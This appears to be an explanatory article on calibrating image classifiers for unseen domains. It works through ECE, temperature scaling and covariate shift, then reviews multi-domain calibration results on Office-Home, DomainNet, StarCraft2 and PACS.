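# How many domains are needed to calibrate a classifier for unseen domains

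## Calibration, domains and how the data are divided

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes and reports a confidence between 0 and 1, which should equal the probability that its answer is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, where a doctor should take over when the network's confidence is low. This rule works only if the network is often wrong when its confidence is low and rarely wrong when its confidence is high.

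A classifier's confidence usually stops matching its accuracy when the images come from a new source, such as another hospital or camera. A developer who expects this can collect labelled data under several other conditions and use it to fit a correction to the confidence. Labels cost money, and new conditions are harder to find than new images, so it matters how many conditions the correction needs and whether those used to train the classifier can be reused.

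### Confidence and calibration error

For each input, a neural network with K classes produces K raw scores, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. With two classes and logits (2, 0), the confidence is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88.

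A classifier is calibrated if, for every p, a fraction p of its predictions with confidence p are correct. For example, of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Calibration differs from accuracy. A program that guesses between two equally common classes by tossing a coin, and reports a confidence of 0.5 each time, is perfectly calibrated but right only half the time.

No finite sample contains enough predictions at exactly 0.8 to check the definition directly. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), therefore groups predictions into M bins of equal width by confidence:

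ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here N is the number of predictions, nₘ the number in bin m, accₘ the share of them that are correct and confₘ their mean confidence. Take 100 invented predictions that fall into three bins:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
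| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the classifier's confidence is 95% but its accuracy is 80%.

The choice of bins affects the result. With a single bin, the same 100 predictions have a mean confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.73, so the ECE drops to 8 points, because the slight underconfidence in the lowest bin now cancels part of the overconfidence elsewhere. Small samples tend to raise ECE. In a bin of 25 predictions with a true accuracy of 0.8, the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points from chance alone, and these chance gaps add up because the formula takes absolute values. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of recalibration for language models that act as judges, treats ECE as a secondary diagnostic for such reasons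 and relies mainly on the Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) and log loss. Most of the experiments on calibration domains still report ECE. Differences of a point or less deserve little weight, and ECE can also mislead when the classifiers being compared differ in accuracy.

### Temperature scaling

The standard fix adjusts a network's confidence after training and leaves the network itself unchanged. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. At T = 2, the logits (2, 0) become (1, 0) and the confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.73. At T = 0.5, they become (4, 0) and the confidence rises to 0.98. Scaling doesn't change which logit is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

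To find T, a developer needs labelled examples held out from training. For each candidate value, the developer computes the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(q) over these examples, where q is the probability the rescaled softmax gives the true class. The best T has the lowest average. Suppose the network gives logits (2, 0) on every one of 100 held-out examples and gets 73 of them right. The loss is 0.667 at T = 1 and 0.583 at T = 2, and it rises again as T moves far from 2 in either direction. Setting T to 2 lowers the network's confidence to 0.73, which matches its accuracy.

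On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which fits one parameter on held-out data, cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, which fits about ten thousand parameters on the same data, raised the ECE from 16.53% to 25.49%. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that the best temperature is usually above 1 because networks are commonly overconfident. All of this depends on the training, held-out and test data coming from one distribution, a condition Guo and colleagues stated.

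### What happens in a new domain

A domain is a set of data gathered under one condition, such as photographs, sketches, or the scans of one hospital. Most work on calibration across domains assumes covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes between domains while the relation between an input and its label, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, a drawing of a dog and a photograph of a dog are very different inputs with the same correct label. The assumption can fail, for instance if two hospitals apply different criteria for the same diagnosis.

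Covariate shift can make a temperature wrong even when the labelling rule stays the same, because the right temperature depends on how often the network errs on the inputs it receives. In the example above, the network was right on 73% of inputs with logits (2, 0), and T = 2 gave a matching confidence of 0.73. If the network is right on only 60% of sketches with the same logits, that confidence is 13 percentage points too high, and the sketches need a temperature of about 4.9.

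Measured gaps can be this large or larger. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports an ECE of 1.54% on the training domains and 16.2% on the target for a digit classifier trained on two datasets, one of them photographed house numbers, and tested on a third. A temperature fitted on the old domain does not always help on the new one. For chest X-rays, *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) applied temperatures fitted on the CheXpert dataset to another dataset, MIMIC-CXR. The ECE did not improve consistently. Confidence in wrong predictions rose in all four settings, because the fitted temperatures were below 1 and pushed every probability towards the extremes.

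The problem persists in large current models. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes a vision-language model that estimates, from ten frames, the probability that a robot's attempt at a task succeeded. On 268 held-out episodes with a robot arm that also appears in the training data, its ECE over ten bins was 0.032. On 459 episodes from eight combinations of laboratory, robot and camera view that the robot-specific training had not included, the ECE was 0.148. The model had already been temperature-scaled, with T = 0.9 fitted on held-out validation sources.

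Balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on successes and on failures) also fell, from 95.2% to 78.2%, so the model became worse at the task as well as less well calibrated. In the new domains, its predicted probability of success was often below the actual success rate. A single temperature cannot fully correct this bias, because it moves all probabilities towards 0.5 or all of them away from it. Calibration does not always fail in a new domain, however. On 135 clearly labelled videos from the robotics community, the ECE was only 0.027, although Chen had set aside 65 further clips whose outcome was ambiguous, which probably made the test easier.

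### Adaptation and generalization

There are two families of remedy, which differ in what the developer may know about the target domain, where the classifier will have to work. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the developer has unlabelled data from the target domain. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a calibration method of this kind. It combines a labelled validation set from the training domain with unlabelled target data, estimates the classifier's accuracy on the target, and searches for the temperature at which confidence matches that estimate. Other adaptation methods reweight the labelled examples by the density ratio, which is how much more probable an input is in the target domain than in the labelled data. These methods also need target inputs to estimate the ratio.

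In domain generalization, the developer has no target data, labelled or unlabelled, before deployment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, call this the more valuable and more challenging setting, and note that a large target sample may not exist if the domain is rare. The developer can rely only on variety among the domains they do have. Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, extended this idea from accuracy to calibration. The question of how many domains to calibrate on is part of domain generalization.

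### Three roles and two designs

A domain can play three roles in such an experiment. A training domain supplies data for fitting the classifier's weights. A calibration domain supplies labelled data for fitting the temperature after training. The target domain is used only to measure accuracy and ECE. Many papers call a training domain a "source domain", and some also use the term for calibration domains, which makes their domain counts hard to compare.

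The roles of training and calibration may fall to the same domains or to different ones. In a shared design, each domain that is not the target contributes one sample for training and a separate sample for calibration. In a disjoint design, no calibration domain is also a training domain. With four domains, here the four of the Office-Home dataset, the two designs look like this:

| Design | Art | Clipart | Product | Real |
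|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | training and calibration | training and calibration | training and calibration | target |
| Disjoint | training | calibration | calibration | target |

An experimenter then rotates the roles of the domains. The shared design allows four arrangements, one for each target. The disjoint design allows twelve, because each of the four targets can be paired with any of three training domains.

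The disjoint design calibrates a classifier on domains it was not trained on, where it tends to be less accurate, because the target will also be such a domain. For a network trained on Art, a temperature fitted on Clipart and Product reflects how the network behaves on unfamiliar domains. However, this design leaves less data for training. Gong and colleagues gave 80% of each Office-Home domain to training or evaluation and kept 20% for tuning or calibration. With Real as the target, that division leaves 1,942 images for training on Art alone, against 8,985 for training on Art, Clipart and Product. The calibration sample changes much less, from about 2,250 images in the shared design to about 1,760 in the disjoint one. A comparison of the two designs therefore varies both the number of domains and the amount of training data, unless the experimenter holds the amount of data fixed.

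Three image collections recur in the experiments. *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) introduced Office-Home, which has about 15,500 pictures of everyday objects in 65 classes, spread over the four domains in the table. PACS, from Li and colleagues, has 9,991 pictures in seven classes and is named after its domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the much larger DomainNet, which has about 600,000 images in 345 classes and six domains: clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photographs and sketches.

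Studies of accuracy usually train on every domain except the target. For example, *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020) follows the standard procedure for PACS, training on three domains and testing on the fourth. A disjoint design can't train on all the non-target domains because it reserves some for calibration. On DomainNet, Gong and colleagues used two domains for training, three for calibration and one as the target, which gives 60 possible arrangements.

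Target domains are "unseen" only in a limited sense. Gong and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so a target domain of real photographs was closer to the classifier's earlier training data than one of sketches.

### Two reference points and a ratio

An ECE of 7% on a new domain is hard to judge on its own, so experimenters place it between two reference values. One comes from source-only calibration, which fits the temperature on held-out samples of the training domains and applies it to the target unchanged. This is the ECE a developer gets without any further domains. With temperature scaling, a shared design is the same as source-only calibration, except that it has three training domains while the disjoint design has one.

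Oracle calibration fits the temperature on labelled data from the target domain. This is impossible for a truly unseen domain, but it shows roughly how much a single temperature can achieve. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) made a closely related comparison, in which the classes stayed the same but the test images showed subtypes missing from training. A temperature fitted on the familiar subtypes lowered the ECE on the new ones by 18 to 57%, depending on the dataset. On one dataset, the ECE was still 17.8% on the new subtypes, against 1.4% on the familiar ones. A temperature fitted on the new subtypes themselves closed most of the gap, so much of the remaining error came from using the wrong temperature.

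Gong and colleagues combined the two references into an improvement ratio:

improvement ratio = (ECE source-only − ECE) / (ECE source-only − ECE oracle)

If the ECE is 10% with source-only calibration, 4% with the oracle and 7% with the method under test, the ratio is (10 − 7) / (10 − 4) = 0.5, so the method has removed half of the error that a better temperature could remove. A ratio of 0 means no improvement over source-only calibration, and a negative ratio means the method has a higher ECE.

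The ratio can exceed 1 because the oracle's temperature minimizes the negative log-likelihood on one sample of the target, whereas the comparison uses ECE on another. In the Office-Home arrangement with Clipart for training and Product as the target, one temperature fitted on the two remaining domains gave an ECE of 3.22%, slightly below the oracle's 3.32%. The ratio also becomes erratic when source-only calibration and the oracle have similar ECEs. With Real for training and Product as the target, source-only calibration gave 4.50%, the oracle 3.63% and the pooled temperature 8.1%, for a ratio of about −4.1. Gong and colleagues averaged the ECE over all arrangements before they took the ratio. This keeps such cases from dominating the result but also hides them, so calibration can be clearly worse on particular targets even when the overall ratio is good.

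## Few calibration domains, none used in training: Office-Home and DomainNet

Gong and colleagues posted their study in April 2021 and presented it later that year at ICCV, a computer vision conference, so their results come from ResNet image classifiers of that period. They gave a mathematical reason to expect several calibration domains to work better than one, then tested calibration on two and on three domains in a disjoint design. The results support the idea on average, but on some targets the extra domains made calibration clearly worse.

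### Why variety among calibration domains should help

A developer wants the temperature with the lowest loss on the target but can compute the loss only on calibration data. Let ℓ(x) be the average loss at input x for a given temperature. Let p_T(x) and p_C(x) be the probabilities of x in the target domain and in the calibration data. The target loss is the sum of p_T(x) ℓ(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_C(x) gives

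E_T[ℓ] = Σₓ p_C(x) × w(x) × ℓ(x) = E_C[wℓ], with w(x) = p_T(x) / p_C(x)

The factor w is the density ratio, so the target loss equals a reweighted calibration loss in which inputs that are common in the target get more weight. Pampari and Ermon (2020) state this identity for calibration losses in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*. The identity requires covariate shift, because ℓ(x) must be the same in both domains.

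Without target data, a developer cannot estimate w, so Gong and colleagues bounded its effect instead. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the mean of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares:

E_C[wℓ] ≤ √E_C[w²] × √E_C[ℓ²]

The second factor depends on the temperature, and the developer can compute it from labelled calibration data. The first depends only on how the calibration data differ from the target. Since w averages to 1 over the calibration data, E_C[w²] equals 1 plus the variance of w. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) show in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* that this variance is a function of the Rényi divergence between the two distributions, so it measures how far apart they are and is zero only when they are identical.

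Pooling equal amounts of data from several domains replaces p_C with the average of their distributions. If one domain has too many inputs of one kind and another has too few, the average can be closer to the target than either domain is.

A small example shows the effect. Divide all inputs into three cells, and let the target have 50%, 30% and 20% of its inputs in them. Domain A has the shares 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so its density ratios are 5, 1.5 and 0.29. Their mean square is 0.1 × 5² + 0.2 × 1.5² + 0.7 × 0.29² = 3.01, and the variance is 2.01. The same calculation for other calibration data gives:

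| Calibration data | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Variance of the density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 2.01 |
| Domain B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| A and B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.175 |
| A, B and C | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

A new domain helps only if it moves the average towards the target. Adding domain B to domain A cuts the variance from 2.01 to 0.175. Domain B alone does nearly as well, at 0.21, but a developer who has never seen the target cannot know that B is the better choice. Adding domain C, whose inputs are all in the third cell, raises the variance from 0.175 to 0.68, so three domains are worse than two here.

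A lower variance doesn't always lower the bound. If the loss is 1.0 in the first cell, 0.5 in the second and 0.2 in the third, the target loss is 0.69. Adding domain B to domain A raises the bound from 0.73 to 0.74, because the pooled data contain more high-loss inputs, which increase the second factor. Pooling still helps because it raises the calibration loss from 0.34 to 0.58, much closer to the target loss.

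A related inequality describes this benefit directly. The difference between the target loss and the calibration loss is the covariance of w and ℓ, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations:

|E_T[ℓ] − E_C[ℓ]| ≤ SD_C(w) × SD_C(ℓ)

For domain A, this allows a difference of up to 0.354, and the actual difference is 0.35. For the pool of A and B, it allows up to 0.15, and the actual difference is 0.11. When the variance of the density ratio is small, a temperature that does well on the calibration data must therefore do about equally well on the target.

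Both inequalities need overlapping supports, meaning that every input that can occur in the target must also be possible in the calibration data. Otherwise, computing w requires dividing by zero. Domain C alone would give no bound, since it has no inputs in the first two cells. Images from different domains may well lack this overlap. For example, no drawing made of a few pen strokes resembles a colour photograph pixel for pixel. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes a similar limitation of its own method, which assumes bounded density ratios.

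Overlap alone is not enough either. Cortes and colleagues consider two normal distributions with the same mean, where the target's standard deviation is ten times that of the available data. Every target value is possible in the available data, but a few extreme points receive such large weights that they dominate the rest. For normal distributions, the variance of w is finite only if the standard deviation of the available data is more than about 0.71 times the target's. This favours calibration data that spread at least as widely as the target, which pooling different domains can provide. The condition doesn't determine how many domains a set of photographs and drawings would need. It also concerns the loss, whereas the experiments measure ECE.

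### Three ways to use the calibration domains

Gong and colleagues tested three methods that fit temperatures on the calibration domains. Set-level calibration pools all the calibration images, fits one temperature, and applies it to every target image.

Nearest-cluster calibration accounts for differences within the pool by grouping calibration images with similar features and fitting one temperature per cluster. Features are the numbers a network uses to represent an image. Each new image gets the temperature of the cluster whose centre is closest. If the target consists of clean product pictures, most of its images should fall near clusters of similar pictures, and the messier images in the pool will have little influence.

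Cluster regression uses the same clusters and temperatures but fits a regression to predict the temperature from the features. An image between two clusters gets an intermediate temperature. An image far from all clusters gets an extrapolated one, which can be badly wrong. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) later applied a similar regression to temperatures fitted on whole domains. Gong and colleagues also tried an ensemble that averages the logits from their three methods. As with ordinary temperature scaling, the predicted classes stay the same.

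### Average results

The disjoint design gives 12 splits, or arrangements of the domains, on Office-Home, each with two calibration domains, and 60 on DomainNet, each with three. The average ECE over all splits, in percent, was:

| Method | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 8.66 | 16.99 |
| Source-only calibration | 10.45 | 16.93 |
| Set-level calibration | 6.80 | 7.83 |
| Nearest-cluster calibration | 6.98 | 6.44 |
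| Cluster regression | 6.94 | 9.34 |
| Oracle calibration | 3.94 | 2.00 |

The ensemble reached 6.53% on Office-Home, the lowest apart from the oracle. By the improvement ratio, set-level calibration removed 56% of the avoidable error on Office-Home and 61% on DomainNet, while nearest-cluster calibration removed 70% on DomainNet.

Source-only calibration is a weak baseline on both datasets. It barely changed the ECE on DomainNet and raised it by 1.8 points on Office-Home, probably because the best temperature on familiar images was often too low for unfamiliar ones. On Office-Home, set-level calibration therefore lowered the ECE by 3.7 points compared with source-only calibration, but by only 1.9 points compared with no calibration. On DomainNet, it lowered the ECE by about 9 points in either comparison.

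The abstract gives a larger figure for Office-Home, a fall of 8.86 points in ECE, but this is relative to calibration methods for unsupervised domain adaptation. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) introduced the main one, which recalibrates classifiers already adapted to the target. The paper found that such adaptation makes a classifier more accurate but less well calibrated. The 8.86-point fall therefore reflects a difference between classifiers as well as between calibration methods, and is weak evidence about the value of extra calibration domains.

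The choice among the three methods made no clear difference on Office-Home, where their averages were within 0.2 points of one another. It mattered more on DomainNet, where nearest-cluster calibration and cluster regression differed by 2.9 points. Some regressions failed badly. With Infograph and Painting for training and Real as the target, cluster regression gave an ECE of 24.1%, compared with 7.3% for source-only calibration.

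### Where the extra domains did harm

The averages combine very different outcomes. Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Supplementary Materials for Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, give the ECE of every split. Grouped by target, with ten DomainNet splits for each, the results are:

| Target | Source-only | Set-level | Nearest cluster | Splits where set-level is worse than source-only |
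|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infograph | 24.6 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Quickdraw | 20.2 | 10.0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Sketch | 17.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Painting | 16.8 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 1 |
| Clipart | 11.7 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 3 |
| Real | 11.2 | 13.4 | 9.3 | 6 |

Set-level calibration helped most where source-only calibration was furthest off. On Real, the domain of photographs, it raised the average ECE by about two points. The ten splits with Real as the target divide cleanly. In the four with Quickdraw among the training domains, set-level calibration had the lower ECE every time. In the six with Quickdraw among the calibration domains, it had the higher ECE every time:

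| Training domains | Calibration domains | Source-only | Set-level | Nearest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infograph, Sketch | Clipart, Painting, Quickdraw | 9.1 | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| Infograph, Clipart | Painting, Quickdraw, Sketch | 10.1 | 16.2 | 12.4 |
| Infograph, Painting | Clipart, Quickdraw, Sketch | 7.3 | 19.8 | 9.2 |
| Sketch, Clipart | Infograph, Painting, Quickdraw | 12.3 | 15.2 | 12.7 |
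| Sketch, Painting | Clipart, Infograph, Quickdraw | 7.7 | 18.2 | 4.9 |
| Clipart, Painting | Infograph, Quickdraw, Sketch | 8.1 | 17.9 | 12.3 |

The differences are far too large to come from the choice of test images. Over 1,000 random draws of test images, the margins of error on the ECE values for Real were below half a point. A single temperature was also adequate for the task, since the oracle's temperature gave an ECE between 2.1% and 2.7% in all six splits.

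The most obvious interpretation of the table is that Quickdraw pulled the pooled temperature away from the value that photographs need. Testing this would require removing Quickdraw from the calibration data and leaving everything else unchanged. The four splits without Quickdraw in the pool don't provide that test, because Quickdraw was a training domain in them, so the classifier was different too. Source-only calibration was also worse in those splits, with an average ECE of 14.5%, against 9.1% in the six failures. But this difference doesn't fully explain the results, because the ECE of set-level calibration itself averaged 8.8% in the four splits and 16.4% in the six failures.

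The other targets fit the same reading. Across all 60 splits, set-level calibration was worse than source-only calibration in ten, and all ten had Quickdraw but not Real among the calibration domains:

| Calibration domains | Splits | Source-only | Set-level | Splits where set-level is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickdraw and Real | 12 | 16.4 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Quickdraw without Real | 18 | 13.0 | 11.3 | 10 |
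| No Quickdraw | 30 | 19.5 | 7.1 | 0 |

Every row has three calibration domains, yet the average ECE ranges from 4.4% to 11.3%. Part of this range comes from differences in the targets, because Real cannot be a target when it is in the calibration pool. But the result also depends heavily on which three domains are used for calibration.

Quickdraw is very different from the other five domains in DomainNet. Peng and colleagues made its images by joining the points of strokes recorded in an online drawing game, and collected the other domains through image search. A baseline classifier trained on the other five domains correctly classified only 13.3% of Quickdraw images, compared with 51.9% in the corresponding test on Real. A ResNet-101 trained on Quickdraw itself reached 66.8%, so the drawings are recognizable.

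A domain on which the classifier is often wrong raises the pooled temperature. For example, a hypothetical network gives the logits (2, 0) on every input, and is right on 88% of images from its training domain and 64% of the pooled calibration images. Source-only calibration leaves its confidence at 0.88, while set-level calibration fits a temperature of about 3.5 and lowers the confidence to 0.64. On a hard target, where the network is right 55% of the time, source-only calibration is off by 33 points and set-level calibration by 9. On an easy target, where it is right 80% of the time, source-only calibration is off by 8 points and set-level calibration by 16.

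Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023) isolated this mechanism in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*. They define a dataset's difficulty as the number of wrong predictions divided by the number of right ones. Using the same ResNet-152 throughout, they selected calibration sets of varying difficulty from one set of ImageNet photographs, which kept the domain fixed. Temperatures fitted on sets about as difficult as their ordinary calibration set (0.27) worked well on ordinary test images, while those fitted on much harder or much easier sets worked poorly.

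A harder calibration set can help when the target is hard. On a test set of sketches, Zou and colleagues got an ECE of 15.8% with an ordinary temperature. When they blended that temperature with one fitted on a set that had ten wrong predictions for every right one, the ECE fell to 10.4%. Their method sets the blend from the network's average confidence on the target, so it needs unlabelled target data and doesn't solve the problem for an unseen domain.

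Office-Home shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Set-level calibration was worse than source-only calibration in three of the 12 splits:

| Training domain | Calibration domains | Target | Source-only | Set-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Art, Clipart | Product | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Art | Clipart, Product | Real | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Product | Art, Clipart | Real | 7.2 | 10.8 |

In these three splits, set-level calibration was also worse than no calibration. Clipart, the hardest of the four domains, was a calibration domain in all three. Gong and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 38% when Clipart was the target, against 60% for Product and 62% for Real. Clipart was also a calibration domain in three other splits, where set-level calibration helped. Two of those had Art as the target, where accuracy was only 46%. A hard calibration domain thus seems to do most harm when the target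 is easy.

Difficulty doesn't fully explain the DomainNet results, however. Infograph was as hard as Quickdraw for the baseline of Peng and colleagues, at 13.0%, yet no pool with Infograph and without Quickdraw did worse than source-only calibration. Domain size may account for this. Quickdraw has 500 images per class and Infograph about 150. If the calibration samples were proportional to the size of each domain, Quickdraw would supply 57% of a pool with Clipart and Painting, while Infograph would supply only 29% in its place. Real has about 510 images per class, so including it would also reduce Quickdraw's share, which would fit the lack of failures in pools that contain both. A developer could easily test this by giving each calibration domain equal weight.

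Nearest-cluster calibration reduced the average ECE in the six failures on Real from 16.4% to 9.6%, about the same as source-only calibration. It did worse than source-only calibration in six of the 60 splits, compared with ten for set-level calibration and 15 for cluster regression. This makes it the safest of the three methods on DomainNet for a developer who knows nothing about the target. However, its ECE was slightly higher on some targets, such as Infograph, where one pooled temperature already worked well.

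### Four calibration domains in StarCraft2

Gong and colleagues ran a third test with more domains. They collected images from ten maps of the computer game StarCraft2, treated each map as a domain, and trained classifiers to distinguish six formations of units. They used four maps for training, four for calibration and two as targets. They tested the classifier, a small network on top of a pre-trained ResNet-18, with its ordinary features and with features trained to be domain-invariant, meaning that they change as little as possible from one map to another.

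| Features | Uncalibrated | Calibrated on four other maps | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.36 | 6.30 | 5.17 |
| Domain-invariant | 11.63 | 4.41 | 2.96 |

With ordinary features, calibration on four maps came within 1.1 points of the oracle. Domain-invariant features halved the ECE before any calibration, and calibration lowered it further, so the two methods complement each other. There is no figure for source-only calibration, which might have achieved part of the drop from 23.36% without any extra maps.

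Taken together, the three tests appear to show a steady benefit from more calibration domains. Measured from the uncalibrated network, which is the only starting point that all three have in common, the share of the distance to the oracle rises with each added domain:

| Test | Classes | Training domains | Calibration domains | Share of the distance to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, set-level | 65 | 1 | 2 | 39% |
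| DomainNet, set-level | 345 | 2 | 3 | 61% |
| StarCraft2, ordinary features | 6 | 4 | 4 | 94% |

However, these tests do not isolate the effect of the number of calibration domains. The number of training domains rises with it, and a classifier with more varied training data may need less correction. The tasks also differ in their number of classes, the amount of data and how similar their domains are. Two maps of one game probably have much more in common than a photograph and a few pen strokes, so a temperature should carry over more easily between maps. Even the comparison between Office-Home and DomainNet depends on the baseline. The improvement ratio, measured from source-only calibration, is 56% for Office-Home and 61% for DomainNet.

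The 60 DomainNet splits provide less evidence than they seem to because they reuse the same six domains. Quickdraw is the only domain involved in all ten failures, and if another domain had replaced it, the average for three calibration domains could have been noticeably better or worse. To measure the effect of the number of calibration domains, an experimenter would have to calibrate on every possible combination of one, two and three domains while keeping the classifier, the target and the total number of calibration images fixed.

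## Shared and disjoint domains compared on PACS

Gong and colleagues used only the disjoint design, so their results can't show how it compares with the shared one. *Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports results for both designs on PACS with the same calibration methods. Its main aim was to test a new method on shared domains, with the disjoint design as a side test. Average accuracy was 77.95% in the shared design and 50.20% in the disjoint one, and average ECE was higher in the disjoint design for every method run in both.

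### Separating style from content

An early layer of an image network turns a picture into a stack of grids, called channels. Each channel records how strongly a simple pattern, such as an edge or a colour, appears at each position. Choi and colleagues compute the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of every channel and rewrite the feature map z as

z = σ × (z − μ)/σ + μ

Here, an image's style means μ and σ, and its content means the normalized grid (z − μ)/σ. One image can then take on another's style or content inside the network. The style swap comes from adaptive instance normalization, an existing technique for restyling pictures.

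Take a channel with four positions. Image 1 has the values (1, 1, 3, 3), with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so its content is (−1, −1, 1, 1). Image 2 has the values (10, 2, 2, 10), with mean 6, standard deviation 4 and content (1, −1, −1, 1). Swapping gives two new versions of image 1:

| Version of image 1 | Style from | Content from | Channel values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Image 1 | Image 1 | 1, 1, 3, 3 |
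| Style-shifted | Image 2 | Image 1 | 2, 2, 10, 10 |
| Content-shifted | Image 1 | Image 2 | 3, 1, 1, 3 |

The style-shifted version has high values in the same places as the original, but at a different level and with more contrast. The later layers process each version as usual and produce its logits. Choi and colleagues make the swap after the first residual block of a ResNet-18.

The split can only approximate a change of domain. A sketch also differs from a photograph in its simplified outlines and missing background, and these differences probably remain in the content.

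### Unstable predictions and overconfidence

Choi and colleagues trained a network on three PACS domains and tested it on images from the unseen fourth domain. For each image, they collected four predictions, one with the original style and three with styles from validation images of the training domains. They computed the variance of each logit over the four predictions and averaged it over the classes. Images with a higher variance had a higher ECE, and the method relies on this relationship.

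They then compared the 5% of images with the highest variance to the 5% with the lowest. At the same confidence, the network was right less often on the high-variance images, so it was more overconfident on them. They found the same pattern in a similar test of content, where they added random noise of five strengths to the content instead of swapping it between images.

Choi and colleagues call the comparison of the two extremes a causality analysis, but it shows only a correlation. The difficulty of recognizing an image could make its prediction both unstable and overconfident. The correlation also concerns differences between images, whereas their method fits one temperature for all of them, so it can correct the average overconfidence on a new domain but can't treat the unstable images differently.

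### The temperature objective

Ordinary temperature scaling minimizes the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on labelled validation images. Consistency-guided temperature scaling adds two penalties for predictions that change when the style or the content changes. Let P_T(i) be the class probabilities for image i at temperature T. Let Q_style(i) be the probabilities for the same image with the style of another image j, and Q_content(i) those for its style combined with the content of j. Images i and j belong to the same class. The method chooses the T that minimizes the average over the validation images of

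NLL(i) + λ₁ × KL(P_T(i) ‖ Q_style(i)) + λ₂ × KL(P_T(i) ‖ Q_content(i))

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(P ‖ Q) is the sum of P_k × ln(P_k / Q_k) over the classes k. It is zero when the probabilities P and Q are the same and grows as they differ more. In the published formulas, the temperature applies only to the unchanged image, and the probabilities for the shifted versions stay fixed.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a network gives the logits (2, 0) on every validation image and is right 88% of the time. Minimizing the NLL alone gives T = 1. Suppose also that a new style weakens the logits to (0.5, 0), a confidence of 0.62. With a weight of 1 on the style term and no content term, the best temperature rises to about 1.7, and the confidence on the original images falls from 0.88 to 0.76. With a weight of 3, the temperature is about 2.5 and the confidence is 0.69.

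The weights therefore control the predicted drop in the network's accuracy in a new domain. Choi and colleagues set λ₁ and λ₂ separately for each dataset, using its validation data, and leave the details to supplementary material. A developer can't choose the weights by minimizing the ordinary validation loss, because it is lowest when both are zero. The developer would need another approach, such as treating one of the training domains as an unseen target.

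### Results with three shared domains

In the shared design, Choi and colleagues split each of the three non-target domains into a training part and a validation part. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on the training parts and fitted the corrections on the validation parts. Their comparison includes the three clustering methods of Gong and colleagues, multi-domain temperature scaling (a regression on temperatures fitted per domain) and a temperature fitted on validation images with added noise. The ECE on each PACS target, in percent and averaged over five runs, was:

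| Method | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 11.07 | 12.32 | 1.30 | 14.62 | 9.83 |
| Source-only calibration | 9.70 | 11.30 | 1.01 | 14.21 | 9.06 |
| Noisy validation images | 8.24 | 6.33 | 15.70 | 6.49 | 9.19 |
| Multi-domain temperature scaling | 10.33 | 10.98 | 1.49 | 15.18 | 9.50 |
| Nearest-cluster calibration | 9.92 | 10.82 | 1.30 | 13.16 | 8.80 |
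| Cluster regression | 9.14 | 11.18 | 1.45 | 13.46 | 8.81 |
| Ensemble | 9.89 | 11.33 | 1.15 | 13.86 | 9.06 |
| Consistency-guided | 3.20 | 3.05 | 8.59 | 2.38 | 4.31 |
| Oracle calibration | 3.82 | 5.34 | 1.15 | 4.07 | 3.60 |

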